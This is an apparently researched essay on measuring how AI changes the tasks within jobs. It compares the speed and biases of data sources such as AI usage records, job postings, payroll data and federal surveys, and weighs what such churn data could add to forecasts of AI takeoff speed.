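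In the survey that Anthropic linked to sessions, more than a third of respondents thought their responsibilities were likely to change significantly within 12 months, and 10 percent thought they were likely to lose their jobs. These are only expectations, and the respondents are regular users of one chatbot, of whom 12 percent are women. But Anthropic could ask the same people a year later whether their work had changed, and check whether their sessions had shifted in the months before.

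### Speed and the limits of one company's records

The tax figures also show how quickly usage records can detect change. They registered the surge within a day and the sharp fall on 16 April just as quickly, which no survey or set of job ads could do. Companies take longer to publish the results. Anthropic (2026) released its November 2025 figures in mid-January, and the June edition used survey and session data from as recently as early June. In mid-November, however, the Anthropic dashboard still carried an update date of 26 June. Outsiders can't make a company publish monthly or stop it from changing its categories.

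Changes in a single company's records can also reflect changes in the market rather than changes in work. If law firms moved from Claude to Google's Gemini, Anthropic's data would show fewer legal tasks even if lawyers used AI as much as before. Pooling data from several companies would solve this, but only if they sorted chats the same way. According to Bick and colleagues, Google has matched Gemini use to O*NET's tasks but has not published the task-level data.

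Public files are a partial alternative that anyone can collect without a company's permission. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) takes instructions that people have written for AI agents and shared on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and matches them to 17,951 of O*NET's task statements. But the files come from people willing to publish their methods, and a shared file doesn't show how often anyone uses it. The method also misses any task that O*NET doesn't list.

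Anthropic calls the measures in its index a leading indicator of AI's potential economic impact. They show adoption early, but not how it changes people's work. Researchers learn more about this by talking to employers. For *Working with AI* (November 2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 businesses that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles. These businesses were Anthropic's customers, so they may have gone further with AI than most.

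To connect the two kinds of evidence, researchers could follow a group of workers for several years, with their consent, asking every quarter how they divide their time and linking the answers to records of their AI use at work. If a programmer's use of AI for testing rose in March and the time spent on testing fell by September, the records would have signaled the change six months ahead. The group should include people who don't use AI, to show how much tasks change over the same months for other reasons.

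## How long each source takes to show a change

By the time a churn rate rises, AI has usually been able to do the work in question for a while. The delay has four parts:

total delay = capability to adoption + adoption to reorganised work + reorganised work to record + record to publication

Suppose an AI system becomes able to write reliable software tests in January 2024. A team of programmers starts using it in January 2025, and in July the team moves some of its time from testing to reviewing. Its next job ad, in October, mentions the reviewing, and a data company publishes October's ads in November. The four delays are 12, 6, 3 and 1 months, or 22 months in total. With O*NET as the source, the first 18 months would be the same, but the change would then take years to appear in the data, because O*NET has recently surveyed each occupation about once a decade.

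The first two delays occur in the economy and show how fast AI spreads, which is what a forecaster wants to know. Only the last two, which come from the measurement, make an indicator late. Faster publication can't do much on its own. In the example, it would save at most one month of the 22.

Nobody has measured the first delay task by task. Bick and colleagues' surveys give a rough idea, since 45 percent of American workers were using generative AI for their jobs three and a half years after ChatGPT came out. The second delay is harder to observe, but the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, provides some evidence. Its interviewers ask people who have stayed with the same employer whether their work activities have changed since the previous month. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) divides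 the answers into four groups by the workers' exposure to AI. In every group, an average of 1.1 percent of workers a month reported a change between 2012 and 2026. The rates in all four groups moved together until the end of 2024. Around 2025, the rate began to rise faster in the most exposed group, which includes software developers, bookkeepers and data entry clerks.

The first two delays therefore total a little over two years from ChatGPT's release. The estimate is rough because the most exposed group is only 4 percent of the labour force. Ahn and Carollo's data include roughly 45,000 workers a month, so about 1,800 would be in this group and about 20 of them would report a change. That number would typically vary by four or five by chance. Averaging over 12 months, as Ahn and Carollo do, reduces the noise but makes any turning point harder to date.

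### The sources compared

*What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026), written for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research and grantmaking organisation, reviews the official American sources. The table lists these alongside the private sources. The delay for each source includes any wait for the next survey.

| Source | New data | Usual delay | What it shows | Main cause of false signals |
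|---|---|---|---|---|
| O*NET task ratings | Yearly, for about a tenth of occupations | Years | Tasks that workers or experts consider relevant | Survey schedule and rule changes |
| Job postings | Daily | Days to weeks | Tasks that employers advertise | Rewritten ads, including those drafted by AI |
| Patents | Continuous | 18 months from filing | Inventions that resemble tasks | Inventions that nobody uses |
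| Surveys of AI use | About every three months | Months | Tasks that workers use AI for | Small samples and fixed task lists |
| AI companies' usage records | Continuous, with a few reports a year | Weeks to months | Requests to one company's AI | Changes in who uses it |
| Online career profiles | Monthly | One to two months | Work that people say they do | Later edits and collection errors |
| Private payroll records | Monthly | One to two months | Headcount by age and occupation | The payroll company's mix of clients |
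| Current Population Survey | Monthly | Weeks | Employment by occupation, and whether activities changed | Few respondents in any one occupation |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Every two weeks | Weeks | Whether a firm uses AI | Light and heavy users count the same |
| Census Bureau's linked worker and employer records | Quarterly | 4 to 6 months | Pay and moves between employers | No occupations, so a changing mix of jobs goes unseen |
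| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Yearly | About 6 months | Jobs and pay by occupation | Work shifting to contractors, whom it omits |
| Tax records | Yearly | 1 to 2 years | Earnings, including contractors' | Hours and pay rates are mixed together |

The sources that show a change fastest tend to measure tasks least directly. A firm's yes-or-no answer about AI arrives within weeks but doesn't describe tasks, while O*NET describes them in detail but takes years to show a change. Job postings and career profiles are the main exceptions, since both are quick and describe work, but they depend on what employers and workers choose to write.

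### Do postings come before official standards?

If employers advertise new work before O*NET lists it, job postings shorten the third delay. Chen, Sun and Yuan ran the most direct test so far, using 14 million ads from Chinese listed companies between 2018 and 2022. They matched the ads to a European list of 13,939 skills, and linked the same skills to each occupation's tasks in O*NET's 2018 and 2022 releases. They called a skill "forward-looking" for an occupation if it matched the 2022 tasks but not the 2018 ones. Companies with more AI patents asked for more of these skills, and the researchers conclude that AI lets firms get ahead of official standards.

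The study compares firms with one another, so it doesn't show that ads change before standards do. Firms with more AI patents also listed more skills of every kind, and a longer list will include more of the skills that O*NET later adds, even by chance. Chen, Sun and Yuan partly address this by measuring forward-looking skills as a share of all the skills that didn't match the 2018 tasks. That share was also higher at firms with more AI patents.

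But the size of the effect is unclear. The paper reports that a firm with one standard deviation more AI patents (about 150) listed 1.2 more forward-looking skills per occupation and year. This treats the coefficient of 0.008 as the effect of a single patent. Read the same way, the coefficient of 0.0085 for the share would mean an increase of 1.28, which is impossible because a share can't exceed 1. If the coefficients already refer to a standard deviation, the effect on the number of skills is only 0.008, which is almost nothing.

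Postings very likely show changes in tasks before O*NET does, but O*NET's survey schedule makes it slow to record them. Even a large effect would therefore not show that postings are an early sign of changes in work. O*NET's 2022 release probably included tasks that Americans had been doing for years, so a 2020 ad could mention a task before O*NET did but long after workers had started doing it. The data also end just as ChatGPT was released.

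A better test would use occupations that O*NET has surveyed at least twice. For each task added at the second survey, researchers would find the first month when, say, 5 percent of the occupation's ads mentioned it, and compare that month with the survey date. They should also count the tasks that spread just as fast in ads but that O*NET never added. If 100 new tasks spread in ads and only ten lasted, ads would be a poor early indicator. Researchers could also check the tasks that O*NET dropped, which ads should mention less and less before the drop.

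### Occupational mix and payrolls

Other researchers look for AI's effects in the number of people in each occupation. Deming, Ong and Summers, in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), traced churn in these numbers back to 1880 and found less of it between 1990 and 2017 than in any earlier period. Their findings show that the present can feel turbulent even when the mix of jobs is changing slowly by historical standards. This long record is a useful baseline, but a measure that compares decades can't give early warning.

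The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks the mix of occupations with monthly data. Its first report covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found a broadly stable labour market, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Ahn and Carollo cite a Yale finding from 2025 that the mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* reports that in 2026 the Budget Lab still found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment.

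*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent.

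This gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Departures fell at least as much among young workers in the most exposed jobs as among those in the least exposed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do a task for them, while employment was flat or growing where people mostly use it as an aid. That difference would be hard to explain if AI played no part.

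The payroll figures may still exaggerate the national trend. ADP's sample has few firms with fewer than ten employees and too many workers in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth by about 13 percentage points in ADP's data. In the Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey, the gap was about 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

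Unemployment figures depend heavily on which workers count as exposed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 among the least exposed. Ahn and Carollo found a rise of 1.4 points in their most exposed group and about 0.4 in their two least exposed groups. They used a different exposure score, and their top group is a fifth the size of SIEPR's. AI may be hurting workers in a narrow set of occupations, an effect that disappears when they are averaged into a larger group.

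### Did task measures move first?

On the evidence so far, measures of tasks changed later than measures of hiring. The hiring gap in payroll data opened after 2022, and the most exposed workers in Ahn and Carollo's survey also began to have more trouble finding jobs at the end of that year. Their activities showed no unusual change until about 2025. Both survey series are 12-month averages, so the smoothing can't explain the difference of roughly two years. In American job postings, the shift away from exposed tasks within jobs began in the third quarter of 2023, also after hiring had weakened. Revelio's churn rate doubled only in the first half of 2026.

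Task churn is a poor early indicator of hiring when firms stop recruiting because of what they expect AI to do. Hiring then falls before firms reorganise work, and sometimes before they adopt AI. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) notes that expectations can affect hiring before anyone uses AI, and therefore tracks expected and actual use separately.

But AI may not have caused the early fall in hiring, which began too soon after ChatGPT's release for many firms to have tried it. As with job postings, higher interest rates are a more plausible explanation for the first months. If so, the change in activities around 2025 could be one of the first real signs of AI in the labour market, and the earlier weakness in hiring would be mostly a coincidence.

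Churn may still come before layoffs and a fall in total employment, neither of which has happened on a large scale. But young workers' hiring is an alternative early indicator of both. It changed earlier than churn, and payroll companies can publish the data within two months.

### How long a rise takes to detect

An indicator can be up to date and still take years to show a clear change. Suppose that measured churn normally varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that AI raises it above its usual level by 1 point in the first year, 2 in the second and so on. A common rule is to wait for a rise of two standard deviations, here 4 points. An annual series would take about four years to show a rise that large.

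After four years, the reading has only an even chance of passing the threshold, because its expected value is exactly at the threshold and random error is as likely to lower it as raise it. The forecaster would have to wait six years for an 84 percent chance. Both figures assume that the normal level of churn is known. If it is estimated by averaging only five earlier years, the uncertainty in that average raises the threshold from 4 points to about 4.4.

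Monthly data look like a solution. If each month's reading had the same error of 2 points and the errors were independent, the average of 12 readings would have an error of

2 ÷ √12 ≈ 0.6 points

Two standard deviations would then be about 1.2 points. The average also lags by about half a year because it includes the past 11 months, so detecting a change would take around 1.6 years.

Real monthly errors are not independent. If ρ is the correlation between any two months' errors, the error of the average is

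2 × √((1 + 11ρ) ÷ 12)

| Correlation between months | Error of the 12-month average | Time to a two-standard-deviation rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 points | 1.6 years |
| 0.2 | 1.0 points | 2.5 years |
| 0.5 | 1.5 points | 3.4 years |
| 0.8 | 1.8 points | 4.1 years |

If the correlation between consecutive months is 0.8, the monthly series shows a change no sooner than the annual one. A correlation that high is plausible because consecutive months share much of the same data. Many job ads stay online for more than 90 days, and the Current Population Survey interviews the same people several months in a row. Year-on-year comparisons for March and April also have 11 months in common, so a one-off shock in those months affects both. For career profiles, *Time Travel on Professional Profiles* (Bloom, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports a median gap of 58 days between two readings of a profile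 in Revelio's data, so a typical monthly update reuses many profiles that nobody has checked since the month before.

More frequent readings also create more false alarms. With normally distributed errors, an unchanged series passes the threshold by chance 2.3 percent of the time, or about once in 44 years for annual data. With 12 independent readings a year, at least one would pass the threshold by chance in 24 percent of years. A researcher who checked all 923 O*NET occupations once a year would find about 21 false rises, and could probably give a plausible explanation involving AI for several of them.

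### False alarms and controls

Many false alarms would not be due to chance, and the pandemic is the clearest example. In ADP's records, young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, because office workers could work from home. By November 2022 the gain had disappeared. A monitor that compared exposed with unexposed jobs would have shown a steep decline in 2021 and 2022, and analysts might have blamed AI before ChatGPT existed.

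Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compare the later fall with the level before the pandemic. The gap kept widening, to about 17 points below that level, even after interest rates stabilised and then declined. If the fall were only the pandemic boom wearing off, it should have stopped at the pre-pandemic level. This makes a lasting cause more likely, but AI is not the only possible one. Remote work may make firms less willing to train beginners, and school closures may have left recent graduates less prepared.

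Controlling for these explanations gives mixed results. In the firms that ADP's data cover from 2018 onwards, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates leaves this estimate unchanged, although the sensitivity measure mostly reflects industries that make goods. Controlling for remote work reduces it to 15 points, and controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves it to 9. AI is especially good at what people learn in formal education, so this last control could remove part of AI's effect.

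Other data suggest AI is less important. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes research by Lambert and Schindler in which exposure to remote work accounted for the decline in junior hiring in exposed jobs. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found similar trends by age, but the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. The Danish result seriously weakens the case that AI adoption caused the trend. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that firms are cutting back on junior hiring because they expect AI to improve.

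For churn, the usual control is to subtract the rate in unexposed occupations from the rate in exposed ones. If both have an error of 2 points and their errors have a correlation of r, the error of the difference is

2 × √(2 × (1 − r))

If the correlation between the two groups is 0.9, the error falls to 0.9 points, and an annual series could detect the example's rise in under two years, provided that AI does not affect the unexposed group. If the correlation is 0.5, the error stays at 2 points, so subtracting the unexposed group does not help. Subtracting increases the error in a shock like the pandemic, which pushed the two groups in opposite directions. Researchers should therefore test an alarm rule on the years before 2022 and count how often it goes off. If it goes off during the 2008 recession or the 2020 lockdowns, it needs a better comparison group or a higher threshold.

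Errors in the underlying records need separate checks. Bloom and colleagues found that about one in five American users of LinkedIn, the professional networking site, had rewritten the title or description of a job after leaving it, typically more than four years later. As a result, profiles downloaded in 2026 overstate the use of AI terms in 2022 jobs by around 30 percent. Adding AI terms to old jobs makes the past look more like the present, which would hide some of the real churn. A collection error in June and July 2024 had the opposite effect, making it look as if users were deleting words of all kinds. Saving a copy of the profiles each month avoids the first problem, and checking whether unrelated terms changed at the same time helps to catch the second.

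Revelio Labs' churn figures come from such profiles, and they have already changed. The company first said 94 percent of the churn took place within occupations. In September it put the share at 90 percent, up from 89 in July. It has also removed one chart from the July edition's section on work activities. Revisions are normal for a new series, but they are a reason to wait before treating a jump from 4 to 8 percent as evidence about AI.

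### What federal statistics can and cannot show

Federal statistics can show where employment, pay and hiring are changing, but Beech concludes that they can't yet show whether AI is the cause. The Current Population Survey is fast, but its sample is too small to follow an occupation such as computer programming closely, and a falling response rate may be making it less representative. The Census Bureau's linked records follow workers from one employer to the next, but they include industries and not occupations. The bureau's biweekly business survey asks whether a firm uses AI but not how much. The more detailed Annual Business Survey changes its questions between editions, so it's hard to follow a firm over time.

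Beech points out that the Census Bureau has not linked its surveys of AI adoption to its records of workers. If it did, researchers could check whether firms that adopt AI later hire fewer young people or lose more staff. They would still have to account for the possibility that growing firms are more likely to adopt AI, and the results would arrive four to six months late.

The linked records would also need to include workers' occupations. Employers already send states a quarterly report of each worker's earnings, and some states have begun to ask for job titles and hours too. If every state did so, researchers could separate a change in pay from a change in hours and follow programmers or bookkeepers between employers. This would improve the evidence on employment more than on churn, because job titles don't show which tasks a worker does.

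The cheapest way to measure churn quickly may be to build on the Current Population Survey's question about changed activities. Interviewers could ask the roughly 1 percent of workers who report a change which task they took on or gave up, and whether AI was involved. To distinguish a monthly rate of 1.4 percent from the usual 1.1 at two standard errors in the most exposed group, the survey would need about 4,800 workers in that group, between two and three times as many as it appears to have now. Pooling three months of answers would achieve much the same without new interviews, but the series would be quarterly instead of monthly.

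New federal data may become available. The Department of Labor has announced an AI Workforce Research Hub to publish regular analysis of AI adoption, job displacement and wages, and two bipartisan bills in Congress, the Workforce Transparency Act and the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would require new data collection. Any new survey question will need a year or two of answers to establish its normal level. A survey that starts in 2027 will also have no baseline from before AI came into wide use, so job postings and other archives will remain the only way to compare current churn with churn before ChatGPT.

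## What task data could add to takeoff forecasts

Even a timely and accurate churn rate would be of little use for forecasting takeoff speed if it didn't measure what the forecasts predict. The best-known task-based definition of takeoff speed is the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. It comes from *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

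### From 20 percent of tasks to all of them

Each task is weighted by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that people do with their brains or could do remotely, such as a plumber working out where a leak is. AI could "readily" automate a task if companies would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year. There must also be enough computing power for AI to replace everyone who does the task.

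Davidson measures takeoff from the point where AI automates 20 percent of cognitive tasks, which would add about $10 trillion a year to world output. He chose 20 percent because one or two successes, such as self-driving cars, could push the share to 5 percent, and by 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy.

The model runs on "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation used to train an AI system with the quality of the algorithms:

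effective compute = algorithm quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them. The evidence for this gap is thin. The training run for the language model GPT-3 was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 90,000-fold. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggest a gap of only 10-fold to 100-fold. Davidson considers anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible.

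Three feedback loops speed up the crossing. AI that does part of software research improves the algorithms, AI that does part of chip research makes computation cheaper, and AI that raises output across the economy leaves more money for training. All three increase effective compute, so AI can automate more tasks, including more research. The loops more than halve the length of takeoff in the full model:

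| Calculation | Time from 20 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| Rough estimate with human investment only | 8 years |
| Full model with human investment only | 12 years |
| Full model with AI automation | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 3 years |

The simulations draw the uncertain inputs at random. Their median is lower partly because the gap tends to be smaller in them, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work. A tenth of the simulated takeoffs last less than 0.8 years, and a tenth last more than 12.5 years. Davidson's personal estimate, which allows for factors the model omits, has the same median but a 10 percent chance that takeoff lasts more than 20 years.

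Progress has since been faster than the model assumed. The model's original interactive version had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, but the research group Epoch AI later estimated about 12-fold. If AI did not speed up progress, crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take ten years at the first rate and under four at the second.

The weakest part of the model is the curve that converts effective compute into a share of tasks. Nobody has measured this curve, and critics have found that small changes to its shape can change the predicted dates by a lot. *GATE* (2025), Epoch's model of AI automation, uses a similar curve. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both models follow older forecasts that estimated how much compute human-level AI would need and when that much compute would be available. If progress depends on something else, such as better data or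 a new kind of algorithm, the three-year median could be much too short or much too long.

### Capabilities and impact

Davidson's three-year figure is for a takeoff in capabilities, meaning what AI could do. A takeoff in impact depends on what people use AI for, and caution, regulation and slow decisions can delay that. Davidson has guessed that going from AI being used for 20 percent of economic tasks to over 95 percent would take about ten years if AI stays under human control. Even if both takeoffs started on the same day and proceeded steadily, companies would be using AI for only about 43 percent of tasks when it became capable of all of them. Davidson also thinks that AI well beyond human ability might remove the remaining obstacles, so that much of the impact would come suddenly at the end.

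Other definitions concern only impact. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 that takeoff is slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI improves gradually but companies adopt each improvement so quickly that it still transforms the economy, which is the reverse of the order Davidson expects.

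Churn belongs with impact. It could therefore help to forecast Christiano's kind of takeoff, but it is at best indirect evidence about Davidson's.

### Why churn is not the model's variable

Return to the programmer who spends 50 percent of the week writing code, 30 percent testing it and 20 percent with users. Suppose that these shares also match the tasks' economic value in 2020. The same churn rate can go with very different levels of automation:

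| What happens | Share of 2020 tasks AI could automate | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| AI can write all the code, but the employer bans it | 50% | 0% |
| The employer lets AI write two-fifths of the code, and the programmer spends the spare time testing | 50% | 20% |
| After too many errors, the employer withdraws the AI and the programmer goes back to coding | 50% | 20% |
| AI can do none of the work, but a new safety rule moves a fifth of the week from coding to testing | 0% | 20% |

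The first row shows the difference between what AI could automate and what it does automate. The next two show that churn doesn't reveal the direction of change, because it is just as high when AI takes over a task as when people take it back. Churn also counts both new and lost tasks, although only the losses could be automation.

The weights also differ, because Davidson fixes them at 2020 values, while churn follows the tasks people do now. Suppose AI takes over coding in 2027, programmers start reviewing its code instead, and AI takes over the reviewing in 2029. Churn would rise both times, but the model's variable would rise only once, because reviewing AI-written code had no value in 2020. Davidson acknowledges that a fixed list of tasks is a simplification.

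A rough calculation shows how far apart the two quantities are. In the model, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least

1 ÷ (1 − x)

because people move to the remaining tasks while AI keeps up the old output on the rest. If Revelio's churn rate of 8 percent a year consisted entirely of automation, output would grow by at least 8.7 percent a year from that alone. Even the historical rate of 4 percent would imply growth of 4.2 percent, more than the US economy usually achieves from all causes together. Most churn must therefore be something else, such as people swapping one human task for another, or measurement error.

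### The closest adjusted measure

To get closer to the model, researchers could keep the 2020 weights, count only reductions in human work, and require evidence that AI caused them:

realised automation = Σ v × d × u

Here v is a task's share of all pay in 2020, and d is the proportional fall since then in the human time needed per unit of the task's output. The term u is 1 if surveys or usage records confirm that workers in the occupation use AI for the task, and 0 otherwise.

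When AI writes 40 percent of the programmer's code, realised automation is 0.5 × 0.4 × 1, or 20 percent. The safety rule gives a score of zero because each piece of code still takes as long to write. If AI halves the time needed to write each piece of code and the employer asks for twice as much code, realised automation is 25 percent and churn is zero.

No current source records how much time each task takes per unit of output. Researchers could ask workers in surveys, though workers may not know. A cruder measure would use the fall in total time spent on tasks exposed to AI, weighted by 2020 pay. It would miss cases where demand rises as fast as productivity, because total time would not fall.

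Data on realised automation would still measure impact, but it would also give a lower bound on capability, since AI must be able to do a task before a company can hand it over. That could help forecasters estimate the share of tasks AI can already automate, which they now have to guess. In Davidson's central estimates, going from 1 to 20 percent of tasks takes a 100-fold increase in effective compute. If the share rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, learning that it is 10 percent today and not 1 percent would lower the estimate of the compute still needed for full automation about ninefold. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, that would move the forecast date earlier by a little under a year, which is useful but small compared with the uncertainty about the size of the compute gap.

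### Testing AI on workers' tasks

Researchers can measure capability more directly by giving AI the tasks and asking workers to grade the results. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at the research group MIT FutureTech did this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* to see whether automation comes suddenly or gradually. In a "crashing wave", AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a narrow set of tasks to nearly always succeeding, while in a "rising tide" it improves at most tasks together.

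The test is how the chance of success depends on T, the time a task takes a person:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ T))

If b is far below zero, AI does well on short tasks and badly on long ones, and each new model can handle longer tasks than the last. If b is close to zero, AI does about equally well on tasks of every length, and each new model does better on all of them.

The March 2026 version of the study covered over 3,000 text-based tasks from O*NET and used more than 17,000 evaluations. The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks on which AI could save at least 10 percent of the time. They then prepared realistic examples and had five models attempt each one. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager would accept the work without edits.

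The estimated slope, b, was −0.31 for ordinary office tasks. If AI succeeded at 60 percent of tasks of a given length, it would succeed at about 52 percent of tasks ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues also re-estimated the curve for software and research tasks tested by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a slope of −1.08. On that curve, success would fall from 60 to about 34 percent. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length for office tasks, which look more like a rising tide, than for METR's tasks, which look more like a crashing wave.

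Leading models' success rate on tasks lasting three to four hours rose quickly, from about 50 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65 percent in the third quarter of 2025. In July 2026, Mertens and colleagues published a larger version of the study, with 6,648 tasks and over 60,000 evaluations. The slope was slightly flatter, at −0.27, and the projected success rate for 2030 was 88 to 97 percent, depending on task length.

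These success rates don't measure the share of work that companies could readily automate, because every example came with all the information needed and none required the AI to edit files or talk to colleagues. But the newest models in the analysis date from the third quarter of 2025, and today's are much better.

Gradual progress in capability could still cause a sudden rise in churn. Suppose companies hand over a task only when AI succeeds 90 percent of the time. In the July estimates, the length of task that AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, so a task ten times as long would reach 90 percent only nine months later. With METR's doubling time of four to seven months, the gap would be 13 to 23 months. When success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, short and long tasks reach the threshold close together, after years in which success improved but employers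 changed little.

The change would be more gradual because AI is better at some types of work than others. Its success rate ranged from 50 percent on legal tasks to 69 percent on installation, maintenance and repair, a gap that would take a little over two years to close at the July rate of progress. Churn would also rise more smoothly if employers hand over work bit by bit, with people correcting the errors, as they may do. Comparing success rates with actual automation in the same occupations would show whether employers more often automate gradually or all at once, and how long they take to use what AI can do.

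### Stanford's takeoff tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) is a web page that follows 12 economic series for signs of explosive growth driven by AI. The lab launched it in June 2026 as the Takeoff Tracker and later renamed it the Transformation Tracker. The readings of 1 July 2026 were:

| Evidence of transformation | Series |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private business assets |
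| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; capital's share of value along the supply chain for electronics, and for whichever industry has the highest share |

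Total factor productivity is output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Interest rates were neutral when the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched the tracker and have since moved up, but the lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

The lab fits a straight-line trend to each series, usually for 1997 to 2019, and allows for errors that persist from one period to the next. It then simulates how the series might have behaved after 2019 if it had stayed around its 2010 trend level, and compares the average of the latest year with these simulations. The lab treats an average at or above the 95th percentile as strong evidence, one from the 80th to the 95th as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory evidence.

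Under this rule, an old trend counts as evidence if it merely continues. Both series with strong readings were already rising before generative AI and might well have scored the same without it. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the series were independent, 2.4 of the 12 would still, on average, reach the mild or strong category by chance. Six did, but several of those series overlap.

The tracker has no measure of tasks. The lab chose "direct measures of economic impact rather than more leading, speculative indicators". That makes false alarms less likely, but most of the series would move only after AI had started to transform the economy. Interest rates are a partial exception, because people who expect to become much richer save less, which pushes rates up in advance.

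Churn could give earlier warning, but it would be hard to add under the lab's rules. The online job ads that Deming and Noray used begin in 2007, so they give at most 13 yearly readings up to 2019, and a deep recession distorted some of those. An estimate of churn's normal range from so short a record would be very uncertain.

### What a churn signal would be worth

Suppose that a forecaster gives even odds to a fast takeoff, lasting less than three years, and a slow one. Churn then rises above its alarm threshold. The forecaster should update by Bayes' rule:

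new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal if fast ÷ chance of the signal if slow)

If the signal has a 30 percent chance of appearing under a fast takeoff and a 15 percent chance under a slow one, seeing it would raise the probability of a fast takeoff from 50 to 67 percent. These numbers are invented for illustration. Researchers could estimate the false-alarm rate from past data, but not the other rates, because nobody has observed a takeoff.

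The absence of a signal is also evidence, though weaker. The chance of seeing no signal is 0.70 if takeoff is fast and 0.85 if it is slow, so seeing none would lower the probability of a fast takeoff to 45 percent. Seeing no signal is the more likely outcome, because the signal appears only 22.5 percent of the time overall.

Delay makes the signal less informative. If a change appears in published data 22 months after AI gains the relevant capability, as in the earlier example of job postings, 61 percent of a three-year takeoff is over before anyone sees the change, compared with 18 percent of a ten-year takeoff. A late indicator loses most of its value in a fast takeoff, when a warning would matter most. If delay reduces the chance of seeing the signal to 0.12 in a fast takeoff and 0.10 in a slow one, seeing it raises the probability of a fast takeoff only to 55 percent, and not seeing it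 lowers the probability to 49 percent.

More sources would help only if their errors were independent. Two independent signals, each with the original chances, would raise the probability to 80 percent. But AI-written text can affect both job ads and career profiles, so a second signal from the same cause would add little.

### Where takeoff would start

The value of economy-wide churn data also depends on whether AI spreads through ordinary jobs before it automates AI research. In the Epoch AI essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that it will. They estimate that research and development has produced only about 20 percent of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, with much of the rest coming from investment in equipment and the spread of existing knowledge. They doubt that automated AI research would set off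 a runaway improvement in software, because new algorithms get harder to find and are a poor substitute for more computing power and data. Research also takes planning, judgement and often physical experiments. By the time AI can do all that, they expect it to be already widely used in many other jobs.

If they are right, churn should rise a lot before the most dramatic advances in AI, and task data would be well worth collecting.

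Their critics think AI research could be among the first jobs to be automated. AI researchers are very well paid, so replacing them is worthwhile even when AI is expensive to run. Their work is lightly regulated, and AI companies understand it better than any other job. Mistakes also matter less in research, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill add that automating chip design could speed up progress even if better software alone could not. A counterargument is that research means doing what nobody has done before, so AI has fewer examples to learn from.

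The same disagreement affects the models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed GATE, thought the model handled one feedback loop well, in which automation earns money that pays for more chip factories. But Greenblatt could not tell how it dealt with the hardest questions about takeoff, such as how quickly the returns to software research diminish.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Broad automation could account for most of the economic growth while automated research determines how fast AI improves. The historical 20 percent is evidence about growth from a period when only people could do research, so it doesn't settle which would drive a takeoff in capabilities. Davidson's model includes both routes, but AI research is automated earlier than the wider economy. When AI could automate 20 percent of tasks in the whole economy, it might already be able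 to automate 40 percent of those in AI research.

A takeoff that began in research would barely change economy-wide churn. Davidson estimates that tens of thousands of people work on software for the most advanced AI. If 50,000 of them worked in the United States and replaced all their tasks in a year, churn among 160 million American workers would rise by about 0.03 percentage points.

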